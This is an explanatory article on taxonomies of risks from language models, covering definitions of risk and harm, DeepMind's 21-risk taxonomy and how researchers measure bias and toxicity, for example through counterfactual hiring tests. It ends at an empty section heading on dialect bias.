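# Taxonomies of risks from language models, and how they change for multimodal and agentic assistants

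## What is a risk taxonomy, and what is it for?

A risk taxonomy is a structured set of categories for the ways a technology may cause harm. Naming and sorting the possible harms lets people look for them one at a time, test for them, record them when they happen and write rules about them.

Most taxonomies of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are recent. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 documents that classify such risks, all but five of them published after 2020, and extracted 1,725 categories and subcategories. The documents do not use terms consistently. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and a company that tests for such leaks learns nothing about the risk of surveillance.

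### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which also lets it write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of these models into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers show the base model examples of good answers and reward the outputs that people prefer, which turns it into a model people can talk to.

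The next stage is system integration, in which developers join the model to other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The last two stages are deployment, when people start to use the system, and monitoring, when developers watch what happens and make repairs. The difference between model and system matters when classifying risks because the same bad outcome can start in the model, in the software around it or in the way someone uses it.

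A multimodal system takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Developers build one by training a model on pictures or recordings as well as text, or by joining several models. An assistant is an AI system that does tasks for a person who instructs it in ordinary language. An agent plans and carries out sequences of actions with tools such as browsers, code or payment services. Much of what turns a model into an agent is extra software, called scaffolding, that connects the model to the tools and to a memory, and lets it plan, act, take in the result and plan again. A chatbot's mistake usually does damage only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can carry out the mistaken action itself.

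### Harm, risk and failure mode

A harm is an outcome that damages people, their interests, institutions or the environment. A risk is a possible harm, together with its likelihood and severity. A failure mode is a specific way that a system, or its use, goes wrong and may lead to harm. The term comes from safety engineering. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, engineers list the functions of a system or the steps of a process, work out how each could go wrong, and trace the causes and effects of each failure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to "sociotechnical failure modes", which include the conduct of users and of the institutions around a system.

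Not everyone uses these words in the same way. Li and colleagues define risk as "the magnitude and likelihood of harm", a definition they take from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional body, gives seven definitions, beginning with "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and lists them separately from ways of measuring risk. Its committee judged a single agreed set of definitions "not realistic". In a talk quoted in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the risk researcher Stan Kaplan recalled that the society's first committee on the word had spent four years on it, given up, and asked each author to explain clearly what he meant. Epidemiologists use risk to mean a probability alone, regardless of the size of the damage, as HealthKnowledge's *Risk and hazard* explains.

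Definitions of "harm" also vary. The society's glossary limits it to physical or psychological injury or damage. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) extends it to any adverse effect on individuals, groups, systems or environments, so a ruined wetland counts as harm.

A small example keeps the terms apart. Someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take, the chatbot states twice the correct dose, and the person follows it. The false answer is the failure; researchers call it a hallucination, meaning false information that a model presents as fact. The injury, if there is one, is the harm. The risk was there before anyone typed the question. One of the measures in the society's glossary breaks it into three factors:

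Expected damage = P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × average damage, given both

Here the hazard is the wrong dose on the screen, and exposure means that the person takes it.

The numbers of failures, exposures and harms can differ widely, as a clinic study in Kenya shows. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinic staff had used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The reviewers found 115 failures, meaning answers with potentially harmful recommendations, and six of these included incorrect or unsafe dosing. Staff wholly or partly adopted 67 of the 115, which makes 67 exposures. Follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result. It would be a mistake to apply these figures to a person alone at home, because the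 users in Kenya were trained clinicians who could recognise a bad suggestion, and even they adopted more than half of the potentially harmful ones at least in part.

The first factor can also vary for the same model. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which the rate of dangerous medical misinformation without a warning rose from 6.2% to as much as 37.5% under emotional manipulation and adversarial prompts.

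The definition of risk affects how to read a taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues adopt the "possibility" wording and acknowledge that their repository does not capture how likely or severe each risk is. Under Li and colleagues' stricter definition, an entry without those two quantities is only a candidate for a risk. A danger's appearance in one or many taxonomies is not evidence that it is probable.

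### Four ways to sort the same event

Taxonomies sort risks by cause, by kind of harm, by who is hurt, or by the stage of development at which something went wrong. The overdose fits into all four schemes, under a different category in each.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by cause, specifically by accountability. It covers only harm on the scale of a whole society, so suppose that the same wrong dose reaches millions of people. The scheme uses a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether a unified group, such as a company, created the technology and whether its creators expected a major effect on society. Here, both answers are yes. Another question is whether they expected a substantial risk to society. If they did not, the case falls under "worse than expected". If they knew that the system gave dangerous doses and released it anyway for profit, it falls under "willful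 indifference". The harm is the same in both cases, but better testing might have prevented the first, while the second calls for something more like legal liability. The AI Risk Repository also has a causal scheme, which classifies risks by who or what caused them, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release.

Sorting by kind of harm can still leave a choice of categories for an overdose, even though it is a bodily injury. Khan and Prithula's list of 66 types of harm has an entry for bodily injury and another for "health and disease harm" that would fit nearly as well. Many lists of this kind mix harms with the hazards that lead to them. Their best-known predecessor is the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, which has 21 risks in six areas. Slattery and colleagues adapted the repository's own list of domains from that taxonomy, and their list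 has no category for bodily injury. A coder would have to choose between putting the overdose under "false or misleading information", "overreliance and unsafe use" or "lack of capability or robustness".

A chatbot can also cause harm without saying anything false. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were. Chatbots often fail to convey urgency even when they can identify the condition. Someone checking only for misinformation would miss the problem in an answer that names the illness correctly but doesn't tell the user to go to the emergency department.

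When Li and colleagues sort risks by who is hurt, they distinguish the end user, other individuals, communities and society. A person who asks the chatbot about the tablets and then swallows them is an end user. If a parent asks and gives the tablets to a child, the victim never used the chatbot, and a warning on the chat screen protects the child only if the parent heeds it. Khan and Prithula keep a separate list of possible victims that includes living individuals, the dead (whose reputation can suffer), public institutions, animals and ecosystems.

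Sorting by stage means tracing an error, such as a wrong drug dose, to the point in the system's development or use where it arose. The training data may have included a web page with a misprinted dose. Post-training may have rewarded giving a confident figure over asking about the patient's age and weight. At integration, developers may have left out a filter or a link to an up-to-date drug reference, and after release, complaints may have gone unread. A different team could have stopped the error at each stage. Because a fault may enter during data collection but cause injury only after deployment, the taxonomy needs a rule for which of the two determines the stage.

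Real events seldom come with enough evidence for all four classifications. The outcome can be enough to classify an event by kind of harm and by victim, but classifying it by cause and by stage takes an investigation. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* describes a man who developed bromide poisoning, in a case that his doctors linked to ChatGPT. The injury and the victim are clear, but the doctors could not obtain the conversation, so they could not establish what advice the man had received. When they asked ChatGPT about substitutes for chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. That makes the cause plausible but does not confirm it, and it reveals almost nothing about the stage at which the fault arose.

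### What makes a classification good

The criteria that Slattery and colleagues cite come from *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013). The paper defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, where each dimension has at least two characteristics and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The characteristics within a dimension must therefore not overlap, and together they must cover every object.

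A taxonomy can be both complete and free of overlap. Critch and Russell achieve this with a chain of yes-or-no questions, adapted from the fault trees used in safety engineering. Each answer sends a case down one branch, so every case ends up in exactly one category. Critch and Russell acknowledge that meeting both demands doesn't make a taxonomy useful. A taxonomy that sorted AI harms by whether they occurred on a prime-numbered day of the month would also meet both.

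The difficulty starts when the categories also have to be informative, because a real risk has several aspects. The overdose involves a false statement, a user who trusted it too much and a missing safeguard, and a list that aims to cover everything people worry about will have a heading for each. Those headings overlap because they answer different questions. An author can remove the overlap by classifying every risk by the same question, but whatever does not fit that question is then left out or grouped under "Other", as it is in the repository's causal scheme. Slattery and colleagues found both problems in the literature, where many taxonomies are broad but overlapping and others are tidy but incomplete.

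Khan and Prithula's taxonomy shows how hard it is to remove the overlap. They designed their categories to be mutually exclusive, yet fraud appears both among harms to companies and the economy and among financial harms to individuals. In effect, they split fraud by who is hurt, though they sort the rest of the list by kind of harm. A scam that costs both a bank and its customer money belongs in both categories.

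A taxonomy can record the cause, harm, victim and stage of a risk as separate dimensions, so it doesn't have to choose one of them to classify by. The definition by Nickerson and colleagues allows this. But adding dimensions quickly makes a taxonomy large. Four dimensions with five characteristics each give 625 possible combinations, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Nickerson and colleagues want a taxonomy to be concise as well as detailed enough to tell its objects apart, and they note that these aims can conflict.

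They also want a taxonomy to be extendible, since it can only cover the risks people have thought of so far. As published, AI taxonomies are weakest on this point. Slattery and colleagues found that few describe any procedure for revision. Their own repository has a twice-yearly review, a public form for suggestions, and a date on every version. Khan and Prithula instead keep their upper levels stable and leave room for new entries underneath.

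None of these criteria identifies a correct taxonomy, and Nickerson and colleagues doubt that one exists. They advise authors to start with a purpose and use it to choose what to sort by. For example, buyers who care about speed need a different classification of the same computers than buyers who care about ease of use. In practice, many authors skip this step. Nickerson and colleagues judged that 24 of 73 papers proposing taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business relied on little more than their authors' sense of what looked right. Their final test of a useful taxonomy is whether other people use it, which they admit is circular.

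### Uses

People use AI risk taxonomies in at least five ways. Researchers go through the categories to imagine harms that a new system has not caused yet. Developers and auditors use them as a checklist for testing and write test questions for each category. Developers also need a definition of each kind of forbidden material before they can build a filter to detect and block it. People who maintain incident records, such as the AI Incident Database, label each reported event with a category so that others can find and count similar ones. Finally, regulators need categories to define "harm" and "risk" clearly, which is why the United States and the European Union called shared taxonomies "essential" in a 2022 joint roadmap.

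## How was the first broad taxonomy for language models built, and what does it list?

Work on the 2022 taxonomy began at DeepMind in autumn 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The team finished a long draft in summer 2021 and published it that December as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The same 23 people published a shorter, revised version in June 2022 as *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). In it, they wrote that nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive taxonomy of these risks.

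### Workshops and reading

In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues describe starting with horizon scanning, in which people from different fields try to spot problems before there is firm evidence of them. In workshops and discussions, DeepMind researchers collected risks already seen in language models and tried to imagine others. The team then reviewed literature to deepen the analysis and find gaps, drawing on philosophy, political science and gender studies as well as safety tests, policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. Finally, they grouped the risks into six areas by common theme.

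The 2021 report describes the steps in the opposite order. The authors first gathered risks from written sources, then added more from their "own experience and expertise". Neither version gives the number of workshops or a rule for deciding which risks to include, so another group could not repeat the exercise to see whether it produced the same list.

Much of the list had already appeared elsewhere. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about the energy that large models consume and the prejudices in text from the web. They also described how extremists could fill recruitment forums with machine-written posts, and how users could extract personal data from a model. Another source was a 2021 survey by Bommasani and colleagues of "foundation models", large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) acknowledge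 both works in *Language modelling at scale*, the post that announced the taxonomy and DeepMind's language model Gopher.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) supplied three categories of safety problems for chatbots. A chatbot may produce offensive content itself (the "instigator" effect), go along with a user's offensive remark (the "yea-sayer" effect) or give unsafe advice in a dangerous situation (the "impostor" effect). The paper's example of unsafe advice comes from a test of Apple's assistant Siri. A participant mentioned taking OxyContin, an opioid, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until ten. The researchers who ran the test classed the potential harm as death.

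### The 21 risks

The table lists the risks from the 2021 report under the area names used in the 2022 paper. Weidinger and colleagues call a risk "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there is none yet but they think it likely enough to deserve attention.

| Area | Risk | 2021 report | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Observed |
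| | Norms that exclude some people | Observed | Observed |
| | Toxic language | Observed | Observed, as "hate speech and offensive language" |
| | Lower performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Observed |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Observed | Observed, now including other sensitive information |
| | Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Anticipated, now including other sensitive information |
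| | Leaking or inferring other sensitive information | Anticipated | Part of the two entries above |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information | Observed | Observed |
| | Material harm from poor information, for example in medicine or law | Observed | Observed |
| | Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | Observed | Part of the entry above |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Observed |
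| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Code for cyberattacks or weapons | Anticipated | Anticipated, for cyber threats only |
| | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance or unsafe use by people who treat the system as human | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Exploiting users' trust to obtain private information | Anticipated | Anticipated, with manipulation as a separate entry |
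| | Stereotypes from an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Observed | Observed |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental harm from operating models | Observed | Observed |
| | Greater inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Damage to creative economies | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Unequal access to the benefits | Observed | Anticipated |

The 2022 paper also gives the total as 21, but it has only 20 headings. Two mergers removed two entries, and the separate entry for manipulation added one. The format changed more than the list. The 2021 paper illustrates most risks with an invented exchange between a user and a model, and discusses remedies together at the end. The 2022 paper drops the exchanges and gives evidence and remedies for each observed risk, but covers the anticipated risks more briefly.

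The six areas are defined by different criteria. A case counts as a malicious use because of the user's intention, whereas the interaction harms all occur in conversation with a machine. The environmental and socioeconomic harms all appear when many people use the technology. A stereotype can therefore belong to the first area or the fifth, depending on whether it is in the model's text or in the product's female name and voice.

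### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, even if nobody makes a mistake or means any harm. For example, a model can damage a business by revealing a trade secret, or cause severe distress by giving a correct diagnosis to someone who is reading it with no one there to help.

Leaking happens because a model can memorise parts of its training data. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies from the training data. Some contained personal details, which the researchers obtained without malicious prompts. Larger models memorise more. Lee Luda, a deployed chatbot from ScatterLab, had already disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and users brought a class action.

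A model can infer a person's private traits even if its training data contains nothing about them, because it can learn from other people's writing which habits of language go with which traits. By 2021 researchers were already using tweets to predict people's age, political orientation and relapses into addiction. A leak and an inference may look the same to the person whose secret comes out, but they need different remedies. Developers can reduce leaks by removing private data before training, or by using differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much anyone can learn from a dataset about one individual. Neither measure stops a model from guessing a stranger's religion from their prose. For that, Weidinger and colleagues suggest preventing the model from making certain kinds of inference.

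The word "correctly" in this category is awkward. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that an employer who wrongly infers that an applicant is gay can discriminate just as badly as one who infers it correctly. Under their definitions, the wrong guess counts as misinformation, even though the victim, motive and remedy are the same as for a correct guess.

### Malicious uses

This area covers people who set out to cause harm with a model. It includes disinformation but not misinformation, which has its own area. The two differ in intent, so the same false article can fall into either area.

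For each malicious use, Weidinger and colleagues ask what a language model would make cheaper or more effective. Sending a million scam emails already costs very little, but when a victim replies, a person usually has to take over the conversation, which is expensive. A model that could manage the first few exchanges would find the most gullible targets automatically. Someone could also train a model on a person's old messages to impersonate them to a relative. Mass surveillance once took millions of human analysts to read what people wrote, while a language model can learn from a few examples to pick out a particular kind of text. Social networks used this ability to find hate speech, but a government could also use it to find dissent.

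The concern about code came partly from the makers of Copilot, a programming assistant based on GPT-3. They suggested that such tools might make it easier to develop malware that keeps changing its features to escape detection. Disinformation could also aid cyberattacks. In one experiment, professional analysts believed fake reports of security threats written by GPT-2. An attacker could use such reports to distract defenders with bugs that do not exist.

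The main remedy in both versions is to limit who can use a model and to monitor what they do with it. This works only while the developer controls access. Monitoring also requires working out what the user intends, which is rarely clear from the text. A request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist may be a joke or the start of a fraud. Weidinger and colleagues note that telling the two apart may require knowing things about the user that invade their privacy, so a safeguard against one risk on the list can increase another.

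### Environmental and socioeconomic harms

Most risks in the sixth area come from models that work properly. For example, a copywriter can lose their job because a model writes good advertising copy.

Weidinger and colleagues describe four levels of environmental impact: the energy that models use, the emissions from applications built on them, changes in human behaviour, and the metals and other materials in the hardware. They expect applications and behaviour to matter more for total emissions than the models' own energy use, but those effects are harder to measure. Nearly all the figures available in 2022 concerned training. Training Gopher, for example, emitted the equivalent of 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, comparable to one passenger taking about 300 return flights between London and New York. The taxonomy's entry, however, is about operating models, for which the evidence was indirect.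 Amazon's cloud business, for instance, attributed 90% of its demand for machine learning to running models. Making models more efficient may not solve the problem, because it can lead people to do more computation.

Bender and colleagues also ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. The taxonomy lists environmental harm and unequal access as separate entries, which makes it easy to miss that the same people may suffer both.

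Weidinger and colleagues judged the risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term to be relatively low, based on evidence from early AI applications and industrial robots. They worried more that the remaining work would consist of a few well-paid jobs developing the technology and many poorly paid ones checking its output, at a faster pace and with less autonomy. To illustrate how uneven the effects might be, they cited US government projections from the time that customer service jobs would decline by 2029 and that demand for translators would rise rapidly.

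The entry on creative economies covers legal imitation. Copyright protects a particular text, not a style, so a model that writes passable stories in an author's style could reduce demand for that author's work without infringing copyright. Weidinger and colleagues note that cheap substitutes could also give more people access to educational and creative material. The last entry is unequal access, which can reinforce itself. Developers build products for the groups whose languages a model handles well, and those groups, which are often already richer, benefit most.

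### Observed and anticipated risks

Many of the risks labelled "observed" are, in the terms of the previous section, observed failures from which harm is inferred. For example, part of the evidence for material harm in medicine is a test in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and it answered that they should. The failure is alarming, but no real patient was involved.

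Whether a risk is labelled "observed" or "anticipated" also depends on judgement. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed between the two versions, although the central examples stayed the same. One was a college student's blog post that reached first place on the website Hacker News, with few readers noticing that GPT-3 had written it. Unequal access was changed from observed to anticipated, and Weidinger and colleagues do not explain why.

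They expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time. There is now evidence of overreliance from real use. The Kenyan clinic staff in the 2026 paper by Agweyu and colleagues often followed potentially harmful recommendations, and the man with bromide poisoning may also have trusted a chatbot too much. But the taxonomy attributes overreliance to people thinking of the system as human, and neither case establishes that cause. A clinician may accept a bad suggestion because the software is usually right or because the waiting room is full, and a less human-sounding assistant would then make no difference.

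### Tracing a risk to its origin

The 2021 report has a section on the "point of origin" of each risk, the stage of development or use at which it arises. Knowing where a risk comes from can suggest how to address it. Toxic language comes largely from the training data, so developers can select and filter that data. False statements come more from the training process, which rewards likely sentences whether or not they are true, so developers may need to change the model's design. If an assistant presents itself as a submissive woman, the product designers can change its name, voice and script. Deliberate misuse begins with the user, so the natural response is access rules and regulation.

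Weidinger and colleagues call this only a partial guide, with good reason. A risk can have more than one origin. If a model leaks a phone number, the data should not have contained it and the model should not have reproduced it. The origin may also be a poor place to intervene, since checking an answer before it reaches the user can be easier than cleaning a large part of the internet. DeepMind wrote in its Gopher paper, quoted by Clark (2021) in *Import AI 277*, that "many harms due to LMs may be better addressed downstream", for example through later training and monitoring. But in the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues argue that certain risks, including some that come from the data, may be better dealt with during early research and training.

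There is evidence that filtering training data is not enough. Dinan and colleagues describe a chatbot trained on filtered data that produced less offensive language of its own but still responded badly to abuse from users, sometimes with flirtation or counter-aggression. Filtering had reduced the instigator effect but left the yea-sayer effect in place, because a sentence such as "I agree with you" is harmful only as a reply to something hateful.

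Addressing a risk at its origin can also cause a new problem. Tools that detect toxic language wrongly flag text by marginalised groups more often than other text, so a developer who filters with them may produce a model that serves those groups worse. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the whole list of risks when planning remedies. This is probably the best argument for a broad taxonomy, because a team that works only on toxicity has no reason to measure how its filter affects dialect speakers.

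### What the authors left out

Weidinger and colleagues limit the taxonomy to the risks of operating language models. They exclude the harms of making them, such as poor working conditions for data labelers, abuses in the hardware supply chain and the environmental impact of training. They also exclude risks that depend on a specific application, giving a psychotherapy chatbot as an example, but make an exception for general conversational agents. Yet the 2021 report illustrates overreliance with an invented exchange in which a chatbot falsely presents itself as a qualified therapist, which suggests that it is hard to discuss the risks of conversation without considering what people talk about.

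The taxonomy also excludes dangers from systems several steps beyond those of 2021, including superintelligence, for which the authors referred readers to the literature on AI safety. It excludes models that combine language with vision or robotics as well. The authors thought several of their findings would apply to these models, but wrote that such models "require distinct risk assessments". They called the taxonomy a snapshot and a starting point. They did not discuss the benefits of language models, so the taxonomy alone is not enough to decide whether a system is worth having.

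### Who wrote the list

All 23 authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation, and three also held university posts. An obvious objection is that a developer's own experts decided what counts as a risk of its product, without involving the people most likely to be harmed by it.

Weidinger and colleagues concede much of this. In the 2021 report they write that responsible innovation requires dialogue with affected communities and the wider public, but they describe their own work as a collaboration "within our own research organisation" and leave work with outside communities for the future. They explain that a team building a model cannot know every stereotype, because some are known only to the people who live with them or to researchers who spend a long time in the communities affected. A year later they still listed involving further perspectives as a next step.

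How much damage this does depends on how the list is used. The broad headings hold up fairly well, because the literature review included work from race and gender studies and from civil society groups, and "social stereotypes" is wide enough to include a slur that nobody at DeepMind had heard of. But the headings don't specify which slurs to test for or how many failures are acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues say that setting such thresholds accountably requires input from a broad range of people. Consultation has its own drawbacks, because methods for detecting stereotypes may require minorities to hand over more personal data.

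The objection is stronger when applied to the taxonomy's scope. Data labellers might well have questioned a definition that excludes their working conditions. Bender and colleagues asked whether language models were becoming too big, and counted it as a drawback that the models took research effort away from other approaches. None of the 21 risks covers this. Weidinger and colleagues believed every risk they listed had "feasible paths to mitigation". They were willing to question particular applications, such as certain surveillance tools, but their list is based on the assumption that large models will continue to be developed.

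Outsiders would have had difficulties too, because in 2021 only a few research groups and application developers had access to unmodified large models. Employees could test for suspected problems, but most outsiders could not. Weidinger and colleagues treat this as a reason for developers to take on more responsibility. The limited access is an equally good reason to let outsiders examine the models, since otherwise they have to rely on the developer's account of which risks are real.

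## How do bias and toxicity arise, and how are they measured?

The first area of the 2022 taxonomy covers four risks: stereotypes and unfair discrimination, hateful language, norms that exclude people, and worse performance for some languages and groups. These risks come largely from the text that a model learns to imitate.

### What a model takes from its training text

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and pre-training raises the probability of the words that came next in the training text. The model learns prejudices the same way it learns grammar, because both are regularities in the text. If "he" follows "the doctor said that" more often than "she" does, a model that fits the text well will make "he" more probable.

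The method used to choose words can exaggerate a pattern in the training text. Suppose that, when referring to a doctor, a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. If the software picks words at random in these proportions, the output resembles the training text, but if it always picks the most probable word, it refers to every doctor as "he".

A model also learns insults from its training data. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) used Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, to score the roughly eight million web documents used to train GPT-2. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that may make people leave a discussion. By this measure, 4.3% of the documents were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums. At least 40,000 of the documents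 had also been linked on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted.

A model also learns little about whatever its training text lacks. For example, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Deas and colleagues in which the dialect African American English (also called African American Vernacular English) made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

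Post-training can weaken these patterns or add to them. Developers often decide which outputs to encourage by using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that reward models often score text in African American English lower than text in mainstream American English.

### Four risks that need different tests

A stereotype links a group with a trait or a role. When researchers had GPT-3 complete analogies, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Using such a model to make decisions about people can lead to unfair discrimination.

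A single output containing hateful language, such as slurs, threats or incitement to violence, is enough to cause harm. Many stereotypes only become visible across a large number of outputs. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), call these "instance" and "distributional" harms. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male has a distributional problem. Testers can find slurs by reading outputs one at a time, but to find stereotypes of this kind they have to count how often a pattern appears across many outputs.

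A language model can exclude people without insulting them by repeating norms that leave them out. It may define a family as a married man and woman with their biological children, or write "women doctors" as if doctors were otherwise men. Because a model learns from text of a particular period, it can also preserve norms that people have since abandoned. The evidence that Weidinger and colleagues cite for this risk is rather thin. GPT-3 tended to answer with common names such as "America" when the right answer was a rarer one, such as a town in Namibia. This shows a bias toward common answers, which is quite different from denying that a kind of family exists.

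Models can perform worse on language used by a group or about it, which makes them less useful to some people. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, but in 2022 nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training datasets for it. Performance can also vary between dialects of the same language. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-4o-mini, and found that their use of the dialect did not match that of native speakers. However, a model that writes a dialect badly may still understand it, and understanding matters more for most users.

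### Representational and allocational harm

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm that can result. Representational harm is the demeaning, stereotyped or unfair portrayal of a group, or of a person because of their group, as in a story where every Muslim character is violent. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources, opportunities or services, such as jobs or loans. For example, a bank's software might turn down loan applicants because they have Muslim names. This kind of harm can happen without anyone reading an offensive word.

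Representational harm can lead to allocational harm, because a demeaning image of a group can be used to justify treating it badly. But testing for one is a poor substitute for testing for the other. Rauh and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks and found none that directly measured who gets resources or opportunities. Some measured "capability fairness", which is whether a model performs a task equally well for different groups. This is easier to test, and a gap in performance may well lead to harm later, but these benchmarks don't measure whether it does.

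### Changing only the group

In a counterfactual test, researchers change the group named or implied in a prompt, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. DeepMind ran one on its model Gopher and found that the model associated negative sentiment with different social groups. The result depended on the exact wording, and Rauh and colleagues report that the measured gender bias differed between "female" and "girl". StereoSet, an early benchmark, compares the probability a model gives to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it gives to one that goes against the stereotype. Several models of the time had strong stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and profession.

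Hiring tests come closer to allocational harm. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real US job adverts. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers showed 14 models one applicant at a time and asked whether to offer a phone interview. Their measure is:

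Gap = share of White-named applicants who get a "yes" − share of Black-named applicants who get a "yes"

With GPT-3.5, from 2023, only the White-named applicant got a "yes" in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't affect the gap, which is (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points. In a large field experiment, US employers had favoured White names by 1.6 or 2.1 points, depending on the calculation.

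None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are not significant after correction for testing so many models. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence about the older generation comes from a single model.

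A small gap can also hide many changed decisions, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The counterfactual fairness gap avoids this by ignoring the direction:

Counterfactual fairness gap = average of |score for version A − score for version B| over all pairs

For yes-or-no decisions, this is the share of pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs (5.8%). Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did so in 3,643 pairs (15.2%), although its net gap was only 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Some of these differences may reflect the particular names more than race. Even so, an applicant who loses an interview because of their name isn't helped by an opposite mistake in someone else's case.

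### Salaries, summaries and advice

The result also depends on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert and estimate a salary. In every combination of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

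Part of this gap comes from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". A follow-up with 300 résumés used the same descriptions in both versions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male version then got a significantly higher estimate from three of four models in the role of recruiter, but from only one of four in the role of senior expert. The original, larger gap may be closer to what happens in practice, since people often describe men and women differently, but it is less useful for isolating the effect of gender.

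Keita and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because a model can favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. An employer who tests only the interview decision would miss the difference in pay. Keita and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, who compared three tasks and found that bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions and most pronounced in advice on negotiating a salary. In another 2025 study that Keita and colleagues summarise, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

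Bias can also enter before anyone makes a hiring decision, because many recruiters read résumé summaries written by a model. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared nearly one million summaries of résumés in which only the name changed. The summaries differed mainly in their evaluative wording rather than in the facts taken from the résumé. These differences were rare but consequential, and an average over a few hundred résumés could easily miss them.

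### Bias by dialect

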